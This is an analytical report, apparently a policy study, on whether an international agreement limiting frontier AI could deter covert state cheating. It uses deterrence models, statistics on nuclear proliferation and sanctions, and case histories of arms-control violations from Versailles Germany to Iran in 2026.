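The other parties could use a leader's impatience by making part of the penalty immediate, for example by stopping chip deliveries on the day inspectors confirm a violation. But timing would probably favour the cheater more as an agreement aged, because the response window in Gan's model shrinks. After two years the window is 5.7 months, and a leader with an annual discount rate of 0.3 would value a prize 5.7 months away at 87% of its full value.

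A ruler who expects to stay for life may have a much lower discount rate. At 0.1 a year, a prize three years away keeps 74% of its value, so he might be tempted by a slow project that an elected leader would ignore. But an elected government can also have a long horizon, because a weapons laboratory or intelligence agency can keep a project going under several leaders.

A leader who expects to lose office soon may risk cheating. Suppose he cares only about staying in office and has an 80% chance of losing it if he complies. Suppose also that a successful covert project would certainly keep him in office and discovery would certainly remove him. Cheating could then raise his chance of staying from 20% to 100% or reduce it to zero, so the chance of discovery must be at least 80% to deter him. For a leader with only a 10% chance of losing office, that threshold is 10%. Heavier sanctions on the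 country would hardly affect the first leader, because he would be gone when they took effect. A penalty that followed him out of office could work better. If he wanted to avoid prison as much as he wanted to keep office, the threat of prison would halve his threshold to 40%.

### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

The closest statistical evidence on who might cheat comes from studies of which countries tried to build nuclear weapons. Most earlier studies had found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to try. Way and Weeks (2014) argued in *Making It Personal* that this comparison hid a large difference among dictatorships. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments, the security forces and policy. In a party-led regime, other officials can restrain or remove the leader, as Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev.

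The following figures come from Way and Weeks (2012), a draft of the article, so the published figures may differ. The data cover 1946 to 2009 and include one observation per country per year until the country acquires nuclear weapons. For most of the period, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether access to high office depended on the ruler's favour. Historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks repeated the analysis with two different lists of dates.

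On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other list, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. After adjusting for each country's number of neighbours, material capabilities and income, Way and Weeks found that the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes as for other regimes.

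Part of this gap reflects slow programmes. One list has Libya pursuing a bomb for 33 years without building one, and each of those years adds to the personalist total. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes started. In their basic model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. This comparison is more useful for deterrence, but the evidence is weaker because the two lists contain only 15 and 17 starts. Some versions of the result are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

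The proposed explanation is partly about coups. A personalist ruler may fear both foreign intervention and his own generals, so building a strong army is risky. A nuclear programme depends on scientists, who are less able to overthrow him. He also faces few officials who could object to the cost or to international isolation. A covert AI project might appeal to such a ruler for the same reasons, and more strongly if he hoped AI could replace some of the soldiers and police he distrusts.

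The study measures interest in nuclear weapons but not willingness to break a promise. Its data begin more than 20 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, so many of the programmes broke no such agreement. It also measures how a leader rules but not how long he expects to stay in power. A personalist ruler might feel safe for decades or fear a coup next month, so the study does not test the effect of time horizons.

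Evidence on the other types of regime is mixed. Way and Weeks cite research by Miller and Sagan suggesting that democracies that join the NPT keep their commitments more durably. They also cite Matthew Kroenig, who found that democracies were more prone to proliferate and suggested that voters sometimes favour the bomb. Party-led regimes have officials who can stop a reckless leader, but those officials may support a covert project if they fear the rival too. It seems reasonable to expect more trouble from personalist rulers, but any difference between democracies and party-led regimes is unproven.

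These averages cannot predict what the United States or China would do. Even personalist regimes spent at least 93% of their years without pursuing nuclear weapons, while Iran, which Way and Weeks do not class as personalist, did pursue them. A country can also change category without changing its constitution. Way and Weeks class China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin. They propose that personalist leaders seek nuclear weapons mainly for protection from foreign intervention. Nuclear powers already have that protection, so the finding may be more relevant to smaller states that could host a covert project or start their own.

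### Whether treaties restrain the states that sign them

No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and only North Korea has withdrawn. But most members may never have wanted them, in which case their compliance shows little about deterrence.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with a treaty because it asks for little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do, and they expected deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore does not show that weak penalties would be enough for a demanding one.

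Simply comparing treaty members with non-members can be misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon and all of them sign a treaty banning it. Of the 20 that are interested, ten sign and ten don't, and half of each group pursues the weapon regardless. Five of the 90 members then pursue it, or about 6%, compared with five of the ten non-members, or 50%. The treaty appears to have cut the rate by almost nine tenths, although it had no effect.

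Fuhrmann and Li found direct signs of such selection in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, a study of when 109 eligible states ratified treaties creating regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts, which gave them more reason to want nuclear weapons, or if they had nuclear-related resources, which made them better able to build such weapons.

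The most careful attempt to deal with selection into the NPT is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that looked similar in other respects. They put the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

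Matching countries this way accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has good reason to look uninterested. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem but calculate that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. But of 13 other studies that CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among treaty members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been so few nuclear programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result. The treaty seems likely to have restrained some countries, but the sixfold gap probably overstates its effect.

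The result would be hard to apply to frontier AI even if it were exact. The average NPT member gave up a weapon it was not close to building, while the United States and China would be limiting a technology they already invest in heavily, so their agreement would be deep in Downs's sense. The few members that wanted the bomb and gave it up would be better comparisons, but their intentions are the hardest to establish.

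Kaplow (2014) argued that when states comply because they expect others to, an institution's compliance record should affect whether its members comply later, and found strong support for this in data on violations of nuclear non-proliferation rules. If the same is true of AI, an unpunished breach would do damage beyond its direct effects, because every government would revise its view of whether the others were complying.

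*Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines when American officials revealed what they knew about other countries' nuclear violations. Governments have reason to hide violations they have found, because publicity can make the remaining members less willing to comply and can expose the sources that detected the cheating. Published lists of violations may therefore omit cases that intelligence services knew about, as well as those nobody discovered. Private warnings could still deter the government that receives them, but other governments learn nothing from them about the risk of being caught.

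### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Selection effects make treaties look more effective than they are, but they can make penalties look less effective. When a threat works, there is no violation to record, so the cases in which governments impose sanctions are mostly failures of deterrence.

Suppose 20 countries consider building nuclear weapons and a great power threatens to sanction any that try. Sixteen depend on its trade or protection and give up the idea. The other four, which are nearly self-sufficient, go ahead, and sanctions stop none of them. Anyone who counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of zero, even though the threat stopped 16 of the 20 potential programmes.

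The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions became a credible threat to proliferators in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring them. Since then, he finds, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred countries from starting new ones. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were also less likely to start one.

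Sanctions may not have caused the fall in new programmes, since the NPT came into force in 1970 and supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports during the same decade. The link with dependence on the United States is better evidence for the effect of sanctions, because a general change in attitudes should have affected independent countries too. However, countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection and so had less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan faced serious threats, yet both abandoned their programmes under American pressure. Their cases show that penalties can sometimes be heavy enough to make a dependent country give up a programme it has already begun, even when the weapon seems very valuable.

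Neither the United States nor China relies on the other for military protection, and each would expect to survive a break in trade. Miller's results therefore suggest that threats of sanctions would work best on third countries that might supply chips to a covert project or house its data centres. They also suggest announcing the penalty before anyone starts.

The reassurance that Schelling thought a threat needs also depends on domestic politics. Bell (2023) attributes much of the success of American non-proliferation policy to American power, but also to a domestic consensus on the policy, which made long-term promises believable. That consensus has weakened. In ISSF, an online forum on security studies, a review of Miller's later book mentions Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party. Beijing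 might therefore doubt that complying would keep chip restrictions from returning.

Enforcers may also choose which violators to punish. Kaplow (2015) argues that they use a violator's policy preferences to judge whether punishment would change its behaviour and how much harm the violation would do if it continued. The rivals of a government bent on dominance would have a very strong reason to stop it but little hope of doing so with sanctions.

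### When inspections endanger the state that accepts them

More inspection may make deterrence easier, but rivals rarely agree to enough of it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) propose that this is because an inspecting country can use the access that reassures it to learn how to defeat the country it inspects. Hostility alone does not explain the rarity, since a review of past agreements in War on the Rocks concluded that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are good.

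In their model, a state can secretly spend k in each period on a weapon, with a chance λ of success. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. S is the total benefit of the deal to both sides compared with having none, and B is how much better the state would do with the weapon than under punishment. A deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλB − k

The left side is the largest reward the state could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from trying to arm. A state that can build the weapon quickly needs much closer monitoring. For example, suppose δ = 0.95, S = 2, B = 9 and k = 0.1. If the project has a 10% chance of success per period, the rival must have at least a 33% chance of detecting it per period. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 81%.

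Coe and Vaynman conclude from the model that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would do no better than if it had armed without one, because its rival would know at once and respond as it would have without a deal. Since the deal also saves both sides the cost of an arms race, they would prefer to keep it.

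This argument implies that good enough inspection can protect an agreement against even a decisive prize, but it requires each period to be short enough that the weapon is unlikely to appear before the rival can react. A sudden advance in AI could violate that condition. The argument also assumes that the deal does not slow the rival's response. A government that had paused its own AI research or given up chips would start further behind than one that had kept racing, so a cheater could gain from the agreement itself.

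In practice, inspectors learn about more than compliance. Coe and Vaynman therefore say that a workable deal must provide both transparency, meaning enough access to deter cheating, and security, meaning a limit on what the inspecting side could exploit. If deterring cheating takes more access than security allows, no deal is possible.

Their evidence comes from three periods of arms competition that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its military stocks were.

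Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. The case is a reason not to punish a refusal of access as if it proved cheating.

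Governments in these cases worried about the trade-off, and often said so. But Coe and Vaynman examined selected negotiations, not every agreement that states made or failed to make, so their cases don't show how often the trade-off was decisive. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control were hard to satisfy because each side refused the inspections that might have reassured them.

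The trade-off could be severe for frontier AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Chips have both military and civilian uses. An inspector inside a data centre might learn about military projects or commercial models, or find weaknesses in its cooling and security. That knowledge would help a rival carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Governments that openly threaten each other with sabotage therefore have more reason to keep each other's inspectors out.

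A country's political system also affects the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspections, because journalists report on them and private companies own many of the relevant sites. A closed state has more to hide from visitors, even when it complies. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. A party-led government might therefore refuse access to an AI facility for reasons unrelated to any covert project.

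Better methods have eased the problem before. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials later decided they could not accept such access at American sites. The treaty eventually allowed continuous monitoring at one production site in each country. American engineers designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. The processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could serve a similar purpose for AI chips if they kept the model and its data secret, though both governments would have to trust the device.

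## Case histories of states caught breaking arms agreements

Six cases, from Germany in the 1920s to Iran in 2026, show what happened between the discovery of a violation and any punishment that followed, which averages over many countries cannot show. Each government hoped for some military gain, and each was caught. The penalties ranged from a delayed treaty to invasion, and North Korea kept the weapon it had cheated to get.

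### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. German generals wanted to restore their country as a great power and began planning secret rearmament in 1920. The treaty allowed Allied inspectors to go anywhere in Germany at any time. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992) counts 33,381 inspections by 1927, all at German expense.

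*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) reports that later research in captured German documents indicated that the inspectors had found all the significant violations of 1920–22, though some violations may never have been documented. But the inspectors couldn't punish anyone, and their governments disagreed about what the violations meant. The French premier thought Germany was acting in bad faith, while the British and Italian prime ministers thought it was mostly unable to do what the treaty required.

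Threats worked when the Allies agreed on them. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, unless Germany met their demands, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms. But France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations. Germany responded with passive resistance, which stopped disarmament inspections for nearly two years.

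A later survey of more than 2,000 sites found Germany complying in 95% of cases. The Allies at first considered the violations in the other 5% serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland. Relations then improved with the Locarno Pact of December 1925, and the inspectors left in early 1927 although their governments knew violations were continuing. A British member of the commission described their departure as a concession made in return for Locarno. As Iklé would have expected, the Allies had come to care more about a promising policy than about past evasions. The inspectors' report of hidden arms stayed secret until a Belgian senator had it published years later, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*.

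Facing History & Ourselves' *Rearming Germany* describes how Hitler expanded the armed forces in secret from 1933, then announced in March 1935 that he was rebuilding the air force and bringing back conscription. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement with him that made the Versailles Treaty's limits on the German fleet meaningless. In 1936 he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and nobody forced them out. Germany conquered much of Europe before the Allies destroyed the regime in 1945. It had gained from rearming for several years before it was punished, and the countries that had failed to stop it also suffered enormous losses in the war.

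### The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outward. This made it harder for either country to prepare a nationwide missile defence in secret. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar deep inside Siberia that had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. American analysts feared it would guide interceptors towards incoming warheads.

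Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, a Soviet official admitted that the radar broke the treaty and wrote that it faced inland to cover missiles coming from the north-east. The Soviet Union therefore probably wanted better warning of an attack, a much smaller prize than a missile shield.

The United States stayed in the treaty and responded slowly. Five years after the discovery, the Pentagon was still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. But the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down. Moscow halted construction in October 1988 and offered to turn the site into a space research centre. The United States demanded more, and in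 September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to demolish the radar without conditions. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported in May 1990 that the work had begun. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a blunder that had made Washington wary of further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

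The Soviet Union clearly lost more than it gained from the violation. It spent heavily on a radar that never went into service, while the United States lost little by withholding a treaty that the Soviets badly wanted. The United States could safely wait because construction was slow and visible from space. It was also lucky to be dealing with Gorbachev, who valued better relations more than his predecessors had.

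### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq and North Korea joined the NPT and then worked secretly towards a bomb. Saddam Hussein wanted to dominate his region and deter Israel and Iran. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it thought would supply a weapon, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre but saw only the declared buildings. They missed the enrichment work for most of a decade, though some of it took place on the same site.

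Saddam lost his nuclear programme because he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, not because he had broken an arms agreement. An American-led coalition drove his army out early the next year, and the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. UN inspectors then uncovered a much larger programme than the coalition had known about. At Versailles the Allies had left the destruction of weapons to the German government, but in Iraq, as Tanner notes, the inspectors carried out the disarmament themselves. The war came before Iraq had a bomb. Iraq might have had one within a few years, and a coalition facing a nuclear-armed Iraq might have hesitated to fight.

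After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons, but it kept poor records and obstructed inspectors, so it couldn't prove it had disarmed. The UN embargo continued, and ordinary Iraqis bore most of the hardship. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons, which removed much of Iraq's reason to cooperate. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons it believed Iraq still had, but found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein was overthrown and later executed.

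North Korea wanted a bomb mainly to protect its ruling family from attack. It joined the NPT in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992. Within months, inspectors found from samples that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1994 the United States prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, then agreed to supply fuel oil and help provide two new reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. North Korea kept the freeze for eight years, but during that time it secretly began working on uranium enrichment.

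In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. By the end of 2017, the sanctions covered most of the country's exports. The sanctions have hurt ordinary North Koreans badly, but the country still has dozens of warheads, and the regime has probably gained more than it lost from the violation.

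The important difference between the two cases was the risk of using force, not the speed of detection. Inspectors caught North Korea almost as soon as they arrived and missed Iraq's enrichment for years. But North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, so an air strike on Yongbyon risked a terrible war. Iraq had no comparable protection in 1991, and its army had already lost.

### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

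The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia inherited the obligation, but Russian officials complained that China and other neighbours were free to build such missiles. A new cruise missile, the 9M729, would let Russia threaten targets across Europe from mobile ground launchers. American intelligence later concluded that flight tests of the missile had begun in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty.

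The United States responded slowly. It put export restrictions on two Russian companies in December 2017, after Russia had reportedly begun to deploy the missile. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The main penalty was a return to unrestricted competition, which is also the penalty Gan's model relies on.

It isn't clear that the end of the treaty left Russia worse off. Russia lost its legal protection against American missiles in Europe, which could reach Moscow within minutes, while most of the United States lies beyond the range of comparable missiles in Russia. In 2024 Washington and Berlin announced plans to station long-range conventional missiles in Germany. But the first such American launcher sent overseas went to the Philippines that April, where it mattered more to China. Meanwhile Russia could keep its missile openly, and Ukraine's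 government said in 2025 that Russian forces had fired it at Ukrainian targets. By then Russia had gained a head start of several years with very little penalty.

Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, gives some reason to think the cost to Russia may grow. In September 2025 Russia proposed keeping the limits of New START, the last treaty on the two countries' strategic arsenals, and Messmer thinks the offer was mainly about avoiding an expensive arms race. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. But the cost of an arms race would come from the wider collapse of arms control, in which the missile played only a part.

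The United States could easily punish Russia's violation of the INF Treaty by leaving it, because some American strategists already found the treaty too restrictive, especially since China was not a party. This made the threat to leave credible but also less effective, because Russia had less reason to think that compliance would save the treaty.

### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and hid work on uranium enrichment from inspectors for nearly two decades, until an exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Whatever Iran's leaders intended, enrichment gave them the option of building a bomb quickly.

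The UN began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006, and in 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the US from the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran then went well past the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

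On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there later that month. Israel and the United States started another war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* gives a death toll of at least 8,000 for the 2026 war.

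The conflict has harmed other countries too. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy shipments usually pass, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that under a June 2026 memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions. The deal later collapsed. The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026) reports that on 1 December the UN secretary general, António Guterres, called the February attack a "clear miscalculation" and said the impasse would probably last.

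Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its capacity to build a bomb survives. Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. Now they cannot locate the 60% enriched uranium, which would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran remains in the NPT, but in November an influential clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, urged the authorities to discuss leaving, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. So far, the violations have harmed Iran far more than they have helped it. It is still unclear whether the strikes have prevented an Iranian bomb or made one more likely.

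### Comparing the six cases

| State | Hoped-for gain | How long unnoticed | Main penalty | Who bore the cost | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Great-power status, later control of Europe | Inspectors soon found the main early violations | Little after 1927 until war in 1939 | Germany and most of Europe | For several years, then it ended in ruin |
| Soviet Union | Better warning of missile attack | Several years | No new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down | Mostly the Soviet Union | No |
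| Iraq | A bomb and regional power | Most of a decade | Forced disarmament, embargo, later invasion | Iraqis, then Saddam; the invaders too | No |
| North Korea | A bomb to protect the regime | About three years for plutonium, several for enrichment | Lost aid, then heavy sanctions | Mostly North Korea's people | Probably, for the regime |
| Russia | A missile able to reach targets across Europe | Up to five years | End of the treaty | Russia, the United States and Europe | Probably, so far |
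| Iran | The option of a bomb | Nearly two decades | Sanctions and two wars | Iranians, their leaders and energy importers | Not so far |

Governments usually took years to respond to a violation. Construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar stopped just over five years after the radar was sighted, and the INF Treaty ended five years after the public accusation over Russia's missile. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years after the exposure of Natanz. For North Korea the delay was 14 years, although negotiations filled much of it. Iraq was the exception, because a victorious coalition could already dictate terms when the inspectors made their discoveries.

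Delays that long could defeat an AI agreement, since they far exceed the 12-month response window in Gan's example. These governments might have moved faster if they had expected their chance to respond to disappear within months. Germany's rapid disarmament after the 1921 ultimatum shows that quick enforcement is possible when the enforcers agree. But Germany's enforcers had just won a war and still had troops in the country, an advantage that no party to an AI agreement is likely to have at the start.

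The outcomes of these cases correspond fairly well to when the penalty came. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran were penalized before they could use what they had cheated to get, and none has gained from the violation. North Korea and Russia faced the main penalty after they had the weapon, and both kept it. Germany had rebuilt its armed forces before anyone fought it, and reversing that took the Second World War. The models in earlier sections would predict this pattern. Iran fits it least well, because the penalty came before it had a bomb but may not have removed its means to build one.

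Nuclear weapons seem to protect a violator from force, though the evidence is less clear than the fates of Saddam and the Kim family suggest. North Korea escaped attack in 1994, 12 years before its first nuclear test, and Germany escaped it in the 1930s because its rivals feared another war. Nor did nuclear weapons protect the Soviet Union from all pressure. It gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted a treaty with the United States, whereas by 2019 neither Russia nor the United States valued the INF Treaty enough to save it. The Soviet radar and the INF Treaty are the nearest precedents for the United States or China cheating on an AI agreement. In both cases the usable penalty against a nuclear power was the loss of cooperation, which worked only when the cheater badly wanted that cooperation.

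Enforcers often lost the ability to monitor a violator after punishing it. Inspections stopped after the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the end of fuel deliveries to North Korea in 2002 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. By contrast, the United States kept pressing the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar without losing access, and Moscow even let a group of American congressmen visit the site in 1987. Countries that sabotaged or sanctioned a covert AI project should expect to lose their inspectors at the declared data centres as well, which would make it harder to tell whether the penalty had worked.

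Informants might fill some of the gap. Allied inspectors in Germany paid people who led them to hidden weapons up to 2.5% of the find's value, capped at 10,000 marks. Tanner thinks the payments worsened relations during inspections. In 2026 the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might turn inspectors into spies. An AI agreement could have a separate body handle rewards, though a suspicious government might not believe that body was separate from the inspectors.

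None of these states was pursuing a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. Nazi Germany came closest, and the others wanted a bomb, a missile or a better radar. A penalty that made Moscow abandon a radar might not deter a state with a chance to dominate the world. But rivals that ignored a few hidden guns might react much more strongly to a project that threatened their independence.

Six cases also can't show how often states gain from cheating. They leave out violations that nobody found, and even a very large programme can stay hidden for a long time, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme did. They also leave out governments that a threat deterred, as do the records of imposed sanctions.

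A secret nuclear programme need not end in either punishment or a permanent arsenal, as Libya and South Africa show. Libya agreed to give up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way there, and gained relief from sanctions. South Africa built six bombs without breaking the NPT, which it had not yet joined. It dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its white government was preparing to share power. A state may therefore give up even weapons it has already built if the fear that led it to build them fades.

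Libya's later history, however, gives a government that is cheating a reason not to stop. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew Muammar Gaddafi and killed him. During the bombing that spring, North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that persuading Libya to disarm had been a way of preparing to invade it.

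## Case histories of states that believed their rival was cheating

A government may break an agreement because it fears its rival already has. The threat that cheating will end the agreement then deters it much less, since an agreement the rival is breaking is worth little. Complying also becomes dangerous, because the rival may win while the government keeps to the agreement.

### How much suspicion an agreement can survive

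Let b be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating, and assume each side has the same chance q of detecting the other's cheating in time. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause (C), 3.2 if it breaks out and the rival doesn't respond (T), 1.0 if both race openly (R) and 0.6 if it waits while the rival breaks out (S).

Against an honest rival, complying brings C, while cheating brings R if the rival finds out in time and T if it doesn't. Against a cheating rival, cheating brings R. Complying brings R only if the government discovers the rival's project in time, and S otherwise. The government therefore complies when

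(1 − b)(C − (1 − q)T − qR) ≥ b(1 − q)(R − S)

The left side is the advantage of complying against an honest rival, multiplied by the chance that the rival is honest. The right side is the disadvantage of complying against a cheat, multiplied by the chance that the rival is one. The table gives the highest suspicion at which a government would still comply, first with Gan's value for strategic control (Z = 4) and then with a larger one. (The calculations in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

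| Chance of timely detection | Highest suspicion, Z = 4 | Highest suspicion, Z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1% | cheats even if it trusts the rival |
| 40% | 43% | cheats even if it trusts the rival |
| 60% | 79% | 27% |
| 80% | 93% | 76% |

A chance of detection that is just high enough to deter a government that trusts its rival won't deter one that is even slightly suspicious. With Gan's numbers, raising that chance from 32% to 40% lets the agreement survive a good deal of distrust. A larger prize requires better detection, because a government loses more if it waits while its rival wins. At 60% detection, a government that sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is cheating would comply if the prize, Z, is 4 and cheat if it is 10.

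One side may be better than the other at detecting cheating. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of being caught but a 90% chance of catching its rival. It can then keep to the agreement even if it thinks there is an 82% chance that its rival is cheating, instead of 43%, because it expects to discover the cheating in time to respond. Good intelligence about a rival therefore makes a government safer to trust and the rival easier to deter.

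### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and began converting its laboratories. Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons and research on them and allow on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the inspections from the final text. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

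According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, shortly before the Soviet Union promised to give up such weapons. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier and harder to treat. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it, alongside laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

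The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight of its plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, though its stockpiles still held only older strains that had not been genetically modified. Soviet aircraft could not have carried the agents to any part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been Europe and China.

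In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia under Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying it.

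### What Moscow believed about Washington

The Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that the Soviets assumed the United States had kept its own biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes interviews with former weapons scientists, who had all been required to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this a crude appeal to patriotism, but Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed it.

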